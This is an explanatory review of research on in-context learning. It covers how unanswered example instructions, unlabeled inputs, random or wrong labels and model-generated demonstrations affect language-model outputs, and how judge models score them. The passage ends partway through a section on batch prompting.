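# What unanswered example instructions in context contribute to model behavior

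## What do unanswered instructions in a prompt leave out?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these single steps:

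p(t₁, t₂, …, t_L) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_L | t₁, …, t_L₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text before the first generated token. It can affect the output only as part of the text after the bar.

Developers produce a base model by training on this prediction task over a very large body of text. They turn it into a chatbot in a later stage, which *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) calls alignment tuning. This stage usually consists of supervised training on instructions paired with answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model toward outputs that people prefer. The aim is assistant-like behavior, meaning that the model answers a user's instruction helpfully and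 then stops. Next-token prediction alone doesn't specifically favor this behavior, because the text after a question on a web page may be an answer, another question, an advertisement or a reader's complaint.

A prompt can change what a base model does without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. This is called in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt contains "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci" and ends with "goodbye->", which makes a French word the likely continuation. Each completed pair is called a demonstration. With no demonstrations, a model picks the output y that maximizes p(y | x, C), where x is the new input and C describes the task. With N demonstrations, it picks the y that maximizes p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)).

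Lampinen and colleagues think this picture is too narrow. For them, in-context learning includes any case where earlier context lowers the model's prediction error on later text, such as role prompts, plain instructions and time series. A list of instructions with no answers also qualifies if it makes the following text easier to predict. But that text may be another instruction rather than an answer, since a fourth instruction is a reasonable guess after three in a row.

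### What a base model does with a bare instruction

Lin and colleagues say that a base model given only an instruction may repeat the question, make up further questions, add related context, or answer in a way people do not like, for example incoherently or unhelpfully. They consider this expected, since nobody trained these models to respond to users.

The fourth habit appears in an example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Asked for three ways in which the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, Meta's base model LLaMA-13B produced a numbered list that repeated the same point three times, that the money supply increases. The model did not lack knowledge in general. A 7-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 35.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 2.74 out of 10 for conversation.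 After tuning on about 3,000 conversations, it scored 37.3% and 5.95. A small amount of material can therefore greatly change how a model answers while adding little knowledge, so it is at least plausible that a prompt could do part of the same job.

These failures are more common in some models than in others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and used another model to judge whether each output answered the question, correctly or not, or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template wrapped the question in a description of a user talking to an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without the template, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, however, answered 100% of the questions without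 a template.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included text that joined questions with their answers in pretraining. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with only the question, 23.8% with four demonstrations, and 0.0% with the template that had helped the other models. The term "base model" describes a stage of training and doesn't guarantee any particular behavior, so an experiment with unanswered instructions needs to first measure what the same model does without them.

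Decoding parameters, the settings that control how tokens are picked, also matter. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports the surprising finding that a base model alone can follow instructions under suitable decoding parameters. Some of the failures that Lin and colleagues list may therefore come from decoding rather than from the missing context.

### Four parts of a demonstration, five versions of a prompt

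A prompt of unanswered instructions is a set of demonstrations with something taken out. To say what, one has to divide a demonstration into parts. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguish four:

- the input distribution, meaning the kind of text the inputs come from, including topic, style and length;
- the outputs, which in classification means the set of possible labels;
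- the correct pairing, so that each input stands next to its own output;
- the format, which for Min and colleagues means the plain fact that inputs and outputs come in pairs.

The table below applies this division to three invented instructions. Every version of the prompt would end with a new instruction, such as "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", and the model would continue from there. Slashes separate the examples, and arrows join an instruction to a response.

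| Version | Examples in the prompt | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Instructions only | Why does bread rise? / Name three sources of renewable energy. / Turn down a dinner invitation in one sentence. | Input distribution | Outputs, correct pairing, pair format |
| (b) Correct responses | Why does bread rise? → Yeast gives off gas, and the dough traps it. / Name three sources of renewable energy. → Sunlight, wind and flowing water. / Turn down a dinner invitation in one sentence. → Thank you for asking, but I can't come on Friday. | All four parts | Nothing |
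| (c) Mismatched responses | Why does bread rise? → Sunlight, wind and flowing water. / Name three sources of renewable energy. → Thank you for asking, but I can't come on Friday. / Turn down a dinner invitation in one sentence. → Yeast gives off gas, and the dough traps it. | Input distribution, outputs, pair format | Correct pairing |
| (d) Responses only | Yeast gives off gas, and the dough traps it. / Sunlight, wind and flowing water. / Thank you for asking, but I can't come on Friday. | Outputs | Input distribution, correct pairing, pair format |
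| (e) Model's own responses | Why does bread rise? → Bread rises because of the yeast. / Name three sources of renewable energy. → Solar, wind and natural gas. / Turn down a dinner invitation in one sentence. → Accept a dinner invitation in one sentence. | Input distribution, pair format | Outputs from outside the model, any guarantee of correct pairing |

Version (a) is an input-only context, and (d) is a response-only context. Version (c) is the open-ended counterpart of the random-label demonstration, which pairs a real input with a randomly drawn label. Version (e) consists of self-generated demonstrations. Its three responses, also invented, illustrate problems that can occur. One is thin, one contains an error (natural gas is not renewable), and one is a new instruction instead of a response. With a stronger model, (e) could look almost the same as (b).

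Versions (b) and (c) differ only in whether the instructions and responses are correctly paired, so comparing them isolates the effect of correct pairing. Comparing (b) with (a) isolates much less, because removing the responses also removes the pairing and the pair format, leaving a list of instructions that resembles a worksheet. If (b) beats (a), the reason could be the information in the answers, their style, or just that every earlier instruction in (b) is followed by something other than an instruction.

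For classification, Min and colleagues got around this by replacing the real inputs with random sentences from an outside corpus, or the real labels with random English words, while keeping the input-label pair format. They also ran prompts with only inputs and only labels, which correspond to (a) and (d). All their tasks were classification or multiple choice, and they warn that extending the method to free text "is not trivial" because the experimenter has to break the link between input and output without changing the distribution of outputs.

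Shuffling, as in (c), does this in principle, but with open-ended responses it also makes the prompt resemble a document full of mistakes, and a model that predicts text may continue making them. A wrong sentiment label is one word, and it would be right beside another review, whereas a sentence about yeast is plainly out of place after a request to turn down dinner. Version (d) leaks information in a different way, because anyone who reads that yeast gives off gas and dough traps it can more or less guess the question. Long responses leak more than short ones. In open-ended work, then, the last two columns of the table describe what the experimenter removed, but some of it may remain in the text.

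### Two meanings of "unsupervised in-context learning"

The literature has used one name for versions (a) and (e), although they are quite different prompts. Lampinen and colleagues use "unsupervised ICL" (in-context learning) for version (a), where the prompt contains example problems without their solutions. They are describing 2024 experiments by Agarwal and colleagues.

Gadetsky and colleagues use the same name for a procedure that fills in the answers. The model first answers every problem in a set separately. In each later round, it answers each problem again with a random sample of the other problems in the prompt, along with its answers to them from the previous round. These answers are pseudo-labels, meaning the model's own outputs used as if they were correct. "Unsupervised" is a fair description because no person supplies an answer, but from the second round on, the prompt contains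 complete pairs of problems and answers. *Self-Evolving GPT* (2024) has a section under the same heading that covers methods in which a model labels existing questions and methods in which it writes whole demonstrations, including the questions.

If self-labeled problems help, the gain could come from the pair format or from information in the model's answers. Version (a) has neither, so a result about one kind of prompt is not evidence about the other.

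### How researchers score assistant-like behavior

Open-ended replies are harder to grade than a classifier's output, which is either right or wrong, because a reply can also be rude, too long, or followed by extra questions. Paying people to grade thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so most experiments use a strong language model as the judge. Three tests of this kind are common.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. Each question has a follow-up that depends on the first reply, such as a request to rewrite that reply so that every sentence starts with A. OpenAI's GPT-4 grades each turn out of 10, and the score is the average over the 160 turns. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B (a version tuned on conversations) scored 6.39, and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99. The second turn matters for prompts like those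 in the table because single exchanges don't show how to continue a conversation.

AlpacaEval evaluates a model by comparing its responses with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that both models respond to 805 instructions, and a judge model gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, which runs from 0 to 100%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. The win rate shows which of two systems ranks higher but not why, and Lin and colleagues object that it tends to favor longer outputs.

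Lin and colleagues built just-eval-instruct (JustEval) to test a prompt of three carefully styled demonstrations, which brought some base models level with tuned ones. The test has 1,000 instructions, 800 for ordinary usefulness and 200 designed to draw out harmful replies. GPT-4 scores the ordinary replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scores the rest on safety. The scores without demonstrations provide a baseline. With only a template around the instruction, the base model Llama-2-7b got 3.05 for helpfulness and 1.57 for safety, while its tuned chat version got 4.10 and 5.00. A helpfulness score near 3 is therefore not evidence that a prompt has had any effect.

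The judges agree with people fairly well. In Zheng and colleagues' data, excluding ties, GPT-4 and human experts picked the same winner in 85% of comparisons, while two human experts agreed in 81%. The judges' main weakness is that they can reward how a response looks. Dubois and colleagues found that the same model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. They then used a regression to separate the effect of length from the effects of the model and the instruction, and computed the win rate as if both responses were equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

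Length is no longer the largest problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judge models on pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. The judges' bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where 0 means no preference and 1 means always picking the markdown. Their bias toward whichever response came first, a serious fault in 2023, was at most 0.04, and some judges favored longer responses while others favored shorter ones. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human baseline is small, but the gap is wide.

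This bias matters when comparing answered and unanswered instructions, because answers in a prompt give the model a layout to copy that bare instructions don't. If version (b) contained neatly formatted answers and outscored version (a), part of the difference could come from the judge's bias toward bullet points. Length control does not remove that bias, and neither do JustEval's separate scores, since the same judge gives all five of the ordinary ones. It would be fairer to remove the formatting from both sets of outputs before judging, or to have people rate a sample.

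## Do inputs without labels help a model classify?

Classification is convenient for testing inputs without labels because the answer is one of a few labels, so an experimenter can remove the labels from the prompt and count the errors. Min and colleagues did this in 2022, in the study that is the source of the four parts of a demonstration listed above. Most later work on the question builds on their result or challenges it.

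The researchers tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to the base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion. One of them, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large after extra training on many supervised datasets laid out as demonstrations. Each model made predictions by two methods, giving 12 combinations of model and method. The 26 datasets cover sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, inference from one sentence to another, question answering and sentence completion. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data, and the researchers ran each test with five different draws. Because their resources were limited, they tested GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter model on only six datasets, with three draws.

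### Two ways to get a label out of a language model

The usual method is direct prediction, the rule given earlier: the program picks the label y that is most probable given the demonstrations and the new input x. Channel prediction turns every pair around and picks the label that maximizes

p(x | y₁, x₁, …, y₁₆, x₁₆, y)

Suppose the input is "Sales fell by a third" and the labels are positive, neutral and negative. A direct model takes the sentence as input and gives a probability to each label. A channel model takes a label as input and gives a probability to the whole sentence. This is repeated for all three labels, and the program picks the one that makes the sentence most likely. Bayes' theorem justifies this choice if the labels are equally common to begin with. For a sentence x and a label y, the theorem is p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x). Since p(y) and p(x) are then the same for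 every label, the label with the highest p(x | y) also has the highest p(y | x).

A direct model reads inputs and produces labels, and a channel model does the reverse. With both methods, the program compares a fixed list of candidates, so rambling or writing another question can't lower the model's score, as it could in open-ended text.

### Taking a demonstration apart

In a dataset of financial news, the sentence "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price" has the label "neutral". The table shows what happens to this example in each version of the prompt and how the change affects the score. Points are percentage points of accuracy for multiple choice and points of macro-F1 for classification. Macro-F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight.

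| Version of the prompt | What the example turns into | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | The sentence, then "neutral" | Reference |
| Random labels | The sentence, then "negative" | 0–5 points below correct labels |
| Foreign inputs, random labels | A sentence about cannabis marketing, then "negative" | 3–16 points below random labels in three of four settings |
| Random English words as labels | The sentence, then "wave" | 5–16 points below random labels in direct models, 0–2 in channel models |
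| Inputs only | The sentence | About the same as no examples, or worse |
| Labels only | "neutral" | About the same as no examples, or worse |

The study is best known for finding that replacing correct labels with random ones lowers scores only slightly. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and MetaICL lost less than one point. With two labels to choose from, about half of random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. They measured how much remained of the gain that correctly labeled examples give over no examples. MetaICL kept 92% of this gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

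Changing the inputs lowered performance more. The researchers replaced them with sentences of similar length from a news corpus and kept the random labels. Performance fell by 3–16 points in three of the four main settings, which were MetaICL and GPT-J, each with direct and channel prediction. It barely changed in the fourth, direct MetaICL. On multiple choice, direct GPT-J did significantly worse with the news sentences than with no examples. So it helps to give a model examples of the kind of text it will have to classify.

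The most relevant comparison for unanswered instructions is between inputs paired with random English words and inputs alone. In channel models, real inputs paired with random words, such as "wave" for a piece of financial news, kept most of the gain (82% for MetaICL and 87% for GPT-J in classification, and 86% and 75% in multiple choice). When the researchers removed the words and left a plain list of inputs, the gain disappeared, and in some cases the score dropped below that of an empty prompt.

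### Why the same inputs stop helping

Both prompts contain the same kind of inputs, and neither contains a usable label. The gain requires inputs arranged in a pattern of pairs. It can't come from the inputs alone, since the plain list also has them, and it can hardly come from the meaning of the random words. The effects of a demonstration's four parts therefore don't simply add up. The input distribution accounted for three quarters or more of the gain inside the pair format and roughly none outside it.

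Min and colleagues think the likely reason is that a series of input-label pairs leads the model to imitate the pattern and give the new example a label. A plain list of sentences just makes another sentence likely, just as a list of instructions makes another instruction likely. Knowing the topic and style of the inputs then does little to help the model choose between "positive" and "negative".

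The researchers also tested two variants in which part of every example stayed constant. In one, the word "answer" followed every input, which was consistently worse than putting random English words there. In the other, every demonstration used the test input, each time with a random label, and this was worse than most other prompts with examples. They suspect that a model treats whatever stays constant as part of the separator between examples. If that is right, a fixed placeholder after each unanswered instruction would not restore the format, because the text after each instruction has to vary the way real outputs do.

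This result holds clearly only for channel models. Direct models, which have to produce a label, lost 5–16 points when random words replaced the label set, because the prompt no longer showed them any labels. Most of their gain came from the labels. When unrelated sentences were paired at random with real labels, Direct MetaICL kept 95% of the gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice. Both channel and direct models benefited most from seeing the kind of text they had to produce. A chatbot produces responses to instructions, as a direct model produces labels for inputs, so this pattern suggests that example responses would help it more than example instructions. That is a guess, though, because it extends a finding about one-word labels to whole paragraphs, and it needs its own test.

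The evidence from this well-known study is also narrow. The experiments that tested parts of the demonstrations separately used nine of the 26 datasets, and the inputs-only results come from MetaICL and GPT-J, neither of which was a strong model even in 2022.

### Do labels really matter so little?

If random labels barely reduce performance, then removing the answers from the examples seems like a small change, since the answers contributed little. Two groups of researchers disputed this claim.

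Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected to the averaging. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was 80 points higher than with entirely wrong ones, and an average over many datasets hides a case like that. They ran 17 classification datasets on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and varied the share of correct labels in the prompt. Then they fitted a straight line:

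accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of correct labels)

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. With direct prediction, it was 0.309 for GPT-J and β₀ was 0.291, so accuracy rises from about 29% when every label is wrong to about 60% when every label is right. GPT-NeoX had almost the same slope, 0.300. In a task with two labels, half of the random labels would be correct, and by this line they would lower GPT-J's accuracy by about 15 points, three times the largest average loss in the earlier study.

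The slope varied between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815. Where it was under 0.1, the models struggled to do the task at all. This weakens the original finding considerably, because bad labels can't lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. Min and colleagues themselves note that three of their direct models, including GPT-J, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

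A second measure from Yoo and colleagues, the ground-truth label effect ratio, asks what share of the gain from demonstrations depends on correct labels:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

A ratio of 0 means that random labels do as well as correct ones, and 1 means that they remove the whole gain. Both this ratio and the slope fell when the prompt described the task in more detail. Channel prediction also lowered the slope, as did calibration, which corrects the model's built-in preference for certain label words. The two studies partly measured different things. The earlier one relied heavily on channel prediction and bare templates and scored F1, while the later one concentrated on direct prediction and scored accuracy.

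Min and colleagues replied that the critics should have drawn labels at random instead of estimating the effect of random labels by interpolating from prompts with negated labels. The objection has some force, because in a task with two labels, a prompt in which every label is wrong still follows a consistent rule, the opposite one, and a model may pick up that rule. But a model that does so is using the labels, which is what the critics wanted to show. The critics also replaced the labels with letters or numbers that have no meaning for the task, keeping the pairing between inputs and labels intact. Models did better with these prompts than with random labels, so they were using the pairing even without meaningful label words.

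The second reply, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023), tested Llama and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks. It measured each model's predictions as the number of demonstrations grew from zero to the most the prompt could hold, rather than fixing the number at 16. This takes less compute than it sounds, because a language model gives a probability to every token in its prompt. A single pass over a long prompt therefore yields the model's prediction for the second example after seeing one, for the third after seeing two, and so on.

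The researchers also recorded the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It can fall a long way without changing accuracy, as long as the correct label remains the most probable. With the longest prompts, random labels lowered it for Llama-2-70B on all nine tasks, by 0.51 on movie-review sentiment, 0.80 on news topics and only 0.04 on one paraphrase task. In natural logarithms, a drop of 0.51 means the probability of the correct label fell to about 60% of what it was. Accuracy often changed much less. Of the Falcon models, only the 40-billion-parameter version lost much accuracy on movie reviews. In a few cases the smaller Falcon models improved with random labels, which the researchers attributed to the models recognizing tasks they had already learned.

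They then built a task that no model could have seen in training, using private messages between two of the researchers. The model had to say who wrote each message, which it could learn only from the labels in the prompt. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than chance. When "positive" and "negative" were swapped, contradicting what the models had learned in pretraining, they followed the new rule only partly. Their accuracy rose above chance, but their confidence leveled off below what they reached with normal labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't flip their labels at all.

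Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier study found that labels mattered so little: it didn't measure probabilities, it stopped at 16 examples, only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and its models may have been close to guessing on some tasks. The claim that a model ignores the pairing of inputs and labels is therefore too strong. But on a task the model already knows, demonstrations with wrong labels can still be better than none, and accuracy may be only slightly lower than with correct labels.

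Neither reply covered the inputs-only prompt. Yoo and colleagues say that they studied only the labels, and that other components of a demonstration, such as the inputs, appear to matter more.

### Correct examples with the wrong kind of input

All of these models are old. In the largest recent test of the inputs, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote the inputs of 32 demonstrations of movie-review sentiment. For example, a sentence calling a film wonderful became one saying that the writer can't call it wonderful. They changed the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. With all 32 rewritten, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, and that of Llama-2-7B from 96.4% to 56.9%. Some models scored lower than they had with no examples.

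The researchers interpret this as a change in the kind of evidence the prompt provides, with the task unchanged. The result could also mean that small models learn a shallow rule from the pairs. A model that relies on single words would repeatedly see "wonderful" next to "negative", much as it would in a prompt with flipped labels. In that case, the experiment is as much evidence that labels matter as it is evidence about inputs.

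A control in the same study tested the input distribution more directly by replacing the inputs with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. Accuracy dropped only mildly, with little or no visible change for Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 models. In 2022, foreign inputs had lowered accuracy by up to 16 points. The prompts may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues used models tuned for chat and put an instruction naming the task and the two permitted answers next to every example. The instruction already supplied much of what a demonstration can teach, so the inputs had less to add.

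Model size and generation also made a large difference. Even the negated reviews had almost no effect on the biggest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models. On logic puzzles with distracting facts added to the examples, the newest large models stayed within about 2% of their normal score. Some of them didn't need the examples. On the hard puzzles, Gemma-4-31B got 87.3% with an empty prompt and 85.9% with eight clean demonstrations, so there was no gain for bare inputs to preserve. In other cases examples still helped a lot. They raised the small Gemma-4-4B from 65.5% to 85.2% on the medium puzzles.

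### Labels in newer models

Studies still occasionally find that random labels barely change accuracy. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) compared correct labels, shuffled labels and labels written by the model on DeepSeek-LLM-7B. All three gave an accuracy of about 0.895 on SST-2, a dataset of movie reviews, and about 0.742 on CR, a second dataset. The Falcon models' accuracy had also changed little on movie-review sentiment, so this result is roughly what one would expect from a familiar task and a coarse measure.

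Most other recent results show the opposite. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) found that mismatched labels weaken the effect of demonstrations and lower accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that Llama base models do worse with randomly corrupted labels than with equally accurate labels they generated themselves. The largest losses occur when a program picks the examples most similar to the new input, as many practical systems do, rather than drawing them at random.

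Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial models built to choose from a fixed set of options by rating how probable each one is for a given text. He replaced 30% of the labels in the pool of examples with wrong ones that were easy to confuse with the right ones. One model lost 7.0 points and six others lost 12.6 on average. Four of those six did worse than with no examples. The first model scored 13.1 points higher with examples deleted than with them mislabeled. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding that even a prompt whose labels are all wrong beats one with no examples.

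Labels matter when the examples resemble the input, because the label of a similar example is often the correct answer. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on political texts by taking a plain vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, without a language model. On two of three datasets, the vote recovered 74–93% of the improvement that the examples had brought to Mistral-7B. When they kept the retrieved texts fixed but reassigned the labels, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score on reports of political violence in Pakistan fell from 0.806 to 0.430, although the prompt still contained the correct definition of every category.

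In the same study, labeled examples drawn at random lowered the tuned model's score in all 12 comparisons, so there is little reason to expect that similar examples without labels would raise it.

### What a list of inputs lacks

The clearest evidence of what labels contribute comes from *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which tested three base models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on sorting short descriptions into dog, cat, bird and fish. With no examples, the models gave the correct word a probability of 0.002 or less, but still ranked it above the other three in at least 80% of cases. They could usually pick the right category, but nothing in the prompt made a one-word answer likely. Eight correct demonstrations with a balanced mix of labels raised the probability to between 0.33 and 0.82, but did not improve the ranking for two of the three models.

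The labels therefore acted largely as a list of permitted answers. When all eight examples carried the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 0% in every model. In a simpler test with only dogs and cats, Liu used the nonsense labels "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models assigned 42–67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Random labels, which keep the right vocabulary, lowered accuracy far less, from 78% to 73% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 78% to 46% in Pythia-1B.

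This also explains why the scoring method matters so much. In the 2022 experiments, the program supplied the permitted answers by comparing a fixed list of labels. Even with that help, listing inputs without labels worked no better than an empty prompt. A model that has to write its own answer doesn't get that help, and the list of inputs doesn't show it which answers are possible or that an answer should come next.

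Few recent studies examine unlabeled examples, and they mostly compare them with labeled ones. *Collaborative Evolution* (2025) used related news items as examples for detecting fake news and gave them invented labels such as "reliable" and "unreliable". Performance "degrades somewhat" without the labels. The items with invented labels even worked better than correctly labeled items from the training data, and the study concludes that the relevance of the examples mattered more than the truth of their labels. This is close to the 2022 result for inputs paired with random words, in which relevant text helps as long as it is paired with something.

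The loss was larger in *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026), which had open models of up to about 8 billion parameters look for advertisements for drugs, gambling and other illegal goods. The share of harmless texts that the model flagged as illegal rose from 8% to 42% when the prompt lacked explicit, meaningful labels. A moderator using such a prompt would benefit from labeling the harmless examples too, because the model can't tell which posts in an unlabeled list are meant to be harmless.

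## When do lists of unsolved problems improve answers?

Reasoning problems seem to be an exception to the finding that inputs alone don't help. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that example problems without solutions can substantially improve a model's performance. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (Liu and Yang, 2026) also cites this work and describes the prompt as consisting "solely of unlabeled inputs". Liu and Yang's own theory is about prompts that also include a few labeled examples.

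Lampinen and colleagues repeat the original paper's explanation that, on a common task such as solving mathematics problems, relevant material in the prompt may be enough to cue skills the model already has. In this process, called task recognition, the prompt helps the model identify a task it learned in pretraining. The model would strictly need the solutions only if the task were truly new.

In support, Lampinen and colleagues cite the 2022 finding that random answers barely hurt performance. But the same study's inputs-only prompts did no better than empty ones, which weakens that support. If relevant inputs can cue a skill, inputs from a familiar classification task should have cued that task. Perhaps they didn't because a sentence of financial news, unlike most mathematics problems, doesn't specify a task. A reader given only news sentences might have to judge their tone, name the company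 or write a summary. Unanswered instructions are more like mathematics problems, since each one specifies its own task.

Lampinen and colleagues conjecture that unsolved examples might work even for a task absent from the training data, if training has narrowed down what one could sensibly do with such inputs. For example, if a prompt lists dates in a dozen inconsistent formats, rewriting them in one format is an obvious thing to do, even for a model that has never seen that task.

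### Later tests on other tasks

The two findings also come from quite different experiments. The classification study used 16 inputs, bare templates, and models not tuned for chat. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, describe Agarwal and colleagues' experiments as scaling to hundreds or thousands of examples. The number of inputs, the model's tuning, a cue to answer, and the familiarity of the task could each explain the disagreement.

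The main weakness of a plain list of inputs is that the model is likely to continue it with another input. Song and colleagues tested a prompt that should avoid this. It opens with a sentence telling the model to expect questions similar to the ones below, then lists the unanswered inputs, and ends with a few complete examples that show the output format. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, rated answers to 200 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, from 1 to 10 and gave its reasons. Each input was a problem together with another model's answer, and the missing output was the rating.

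The researchers had GPT-4o rate everything twice and counted how often the two ratings agreed. Without examples, nearly half of the pairs disagreed. Agreement rose as the researchers added rated examples but hardly changed as they added unrated ones. They suspect that the prompt doesn't suit judging, because every example contains a different question and answer. The test also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it may have missed a benefit of the unrated examples. Still, the test combined a tuned model with a clear cue to answer, and the unanswered inputs had almost no measured effect.

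In the study of illegal advertisements, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, did worse with 32 unlabeled texts than with none. Wu and colleagues think the model couldn't work out the rule from the texts alone. Having too few examples probably wasn't the problem, because most models stopped improving at around 32 labeled examples. Wu and colleagues also found that tuned models beat their base versions in three model families, but every prompt they compared had labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether tuning makes unlabeled inputs more useful.

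Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of quantity in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*. They filled the prompts of two tuned models with up to about a million tokens, then asked for translations into and out of Javanese and Sundanese. Prompts with translated sentence pairs scored highest. Prompts with ordinary web text in one of these languages, without translations, scored lowest by far, so even a very large amount of text didn't make up for the missing translations. Most gains leveled off between about 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, and scores fell as the prompt neared the model's limit.

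The web text resembles the inputs when the model translates from Javanese into English, and the outputs when it translates into Javanese. Its disadvantage was smaller for translation into English. Salim and colleagues also tried instructions with responses, all in Javanese or Sundanese. Like the web text, these contained no translations, but they did about as well as at least one of the two sets of sentence pairs (English and Indonesian). The pair format may have helped, but so may the different kind of text. The researchers also point out that only about half the text in a sentence pair is in the target language.

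These results make it unlikely that more inputs, a tuned model or a cue to answer is enough on its own to improve answers. Of these, only the number of inputs was tested directly, in the judging and translation studies. None of the three studies compared a tuned model with its base version on unanswered inputs, compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one, or repeated the original experiment on solving mathematics problems. Gadetsky and colleagues reported gains on GSM8K for "unsupervised" in-context learning, but their prompts contained the model's own answers.

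### Solved problems can be a poor standard of comparison

In mathematics, there is more evidence about solved examples than unsolved ones, and it affects how to interpret claims about unsolved ones. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models geometry problems with worked solutions. In one experiment, they kept every question and correct final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with copies of the first one. The table shows accuracy for two of Alibaba's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

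| Model | Worked solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6% | 67.0% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Copies of the first | 57.6% | 65.8% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2% | 73.1% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Copies of the first | 67.0% | 70.6% | 3.6 points |

Chung and colleagues emphasize the drop at 128 examples, which they take as evidence that the models use the steps in the solutions. But most of the gain in the smaller model, and about half in the larger one, didn't depend on those steps. It could have come from the questions, the final answers or just a longer prompt in the same layout. A prompt with only the questions would have helped separate these possibilities.

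Solved examples can also make a model worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports an experiment that retrieved the most relevant worked solutions for each question from a set of 114,000. Every reasoning model scored lower than it had with no examples, and more examples lowered the score further. Chung and colleagues saw reasoning models improve with more examples, but the retrieval may explain why the results differ. In their tests on reasoning tasks, models did worse with the examples most similar to the question than with the original set. Adding solved examples often lowered accuracy anyway for models without a reasoning mode, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

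In a setting like this, unsolved problems could beat solved ones and still do no better than an empty prompt.

### Answering similar inputs together

Batch prompting also shows a model unanswered inputs, but it asks the model to answer all of them, which removes any doubt about what should follow the list. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on up to 15 questions at a time from the same dataset. Across 13 benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 75.0% for single questions to 78.2% for batches of 15, while average reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens to 710.

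It is hard to say how much of this gain came from seeing the other questions. When a model got a question by itself, it sometimes reasoned for so long that it ran out of tokens, and the researchers scored that as an error. Earlier answers could also have helped with later ones. In a batch of b questions, the probability of the answer to question i is

p(yᵢ | x₁, …, x_b, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

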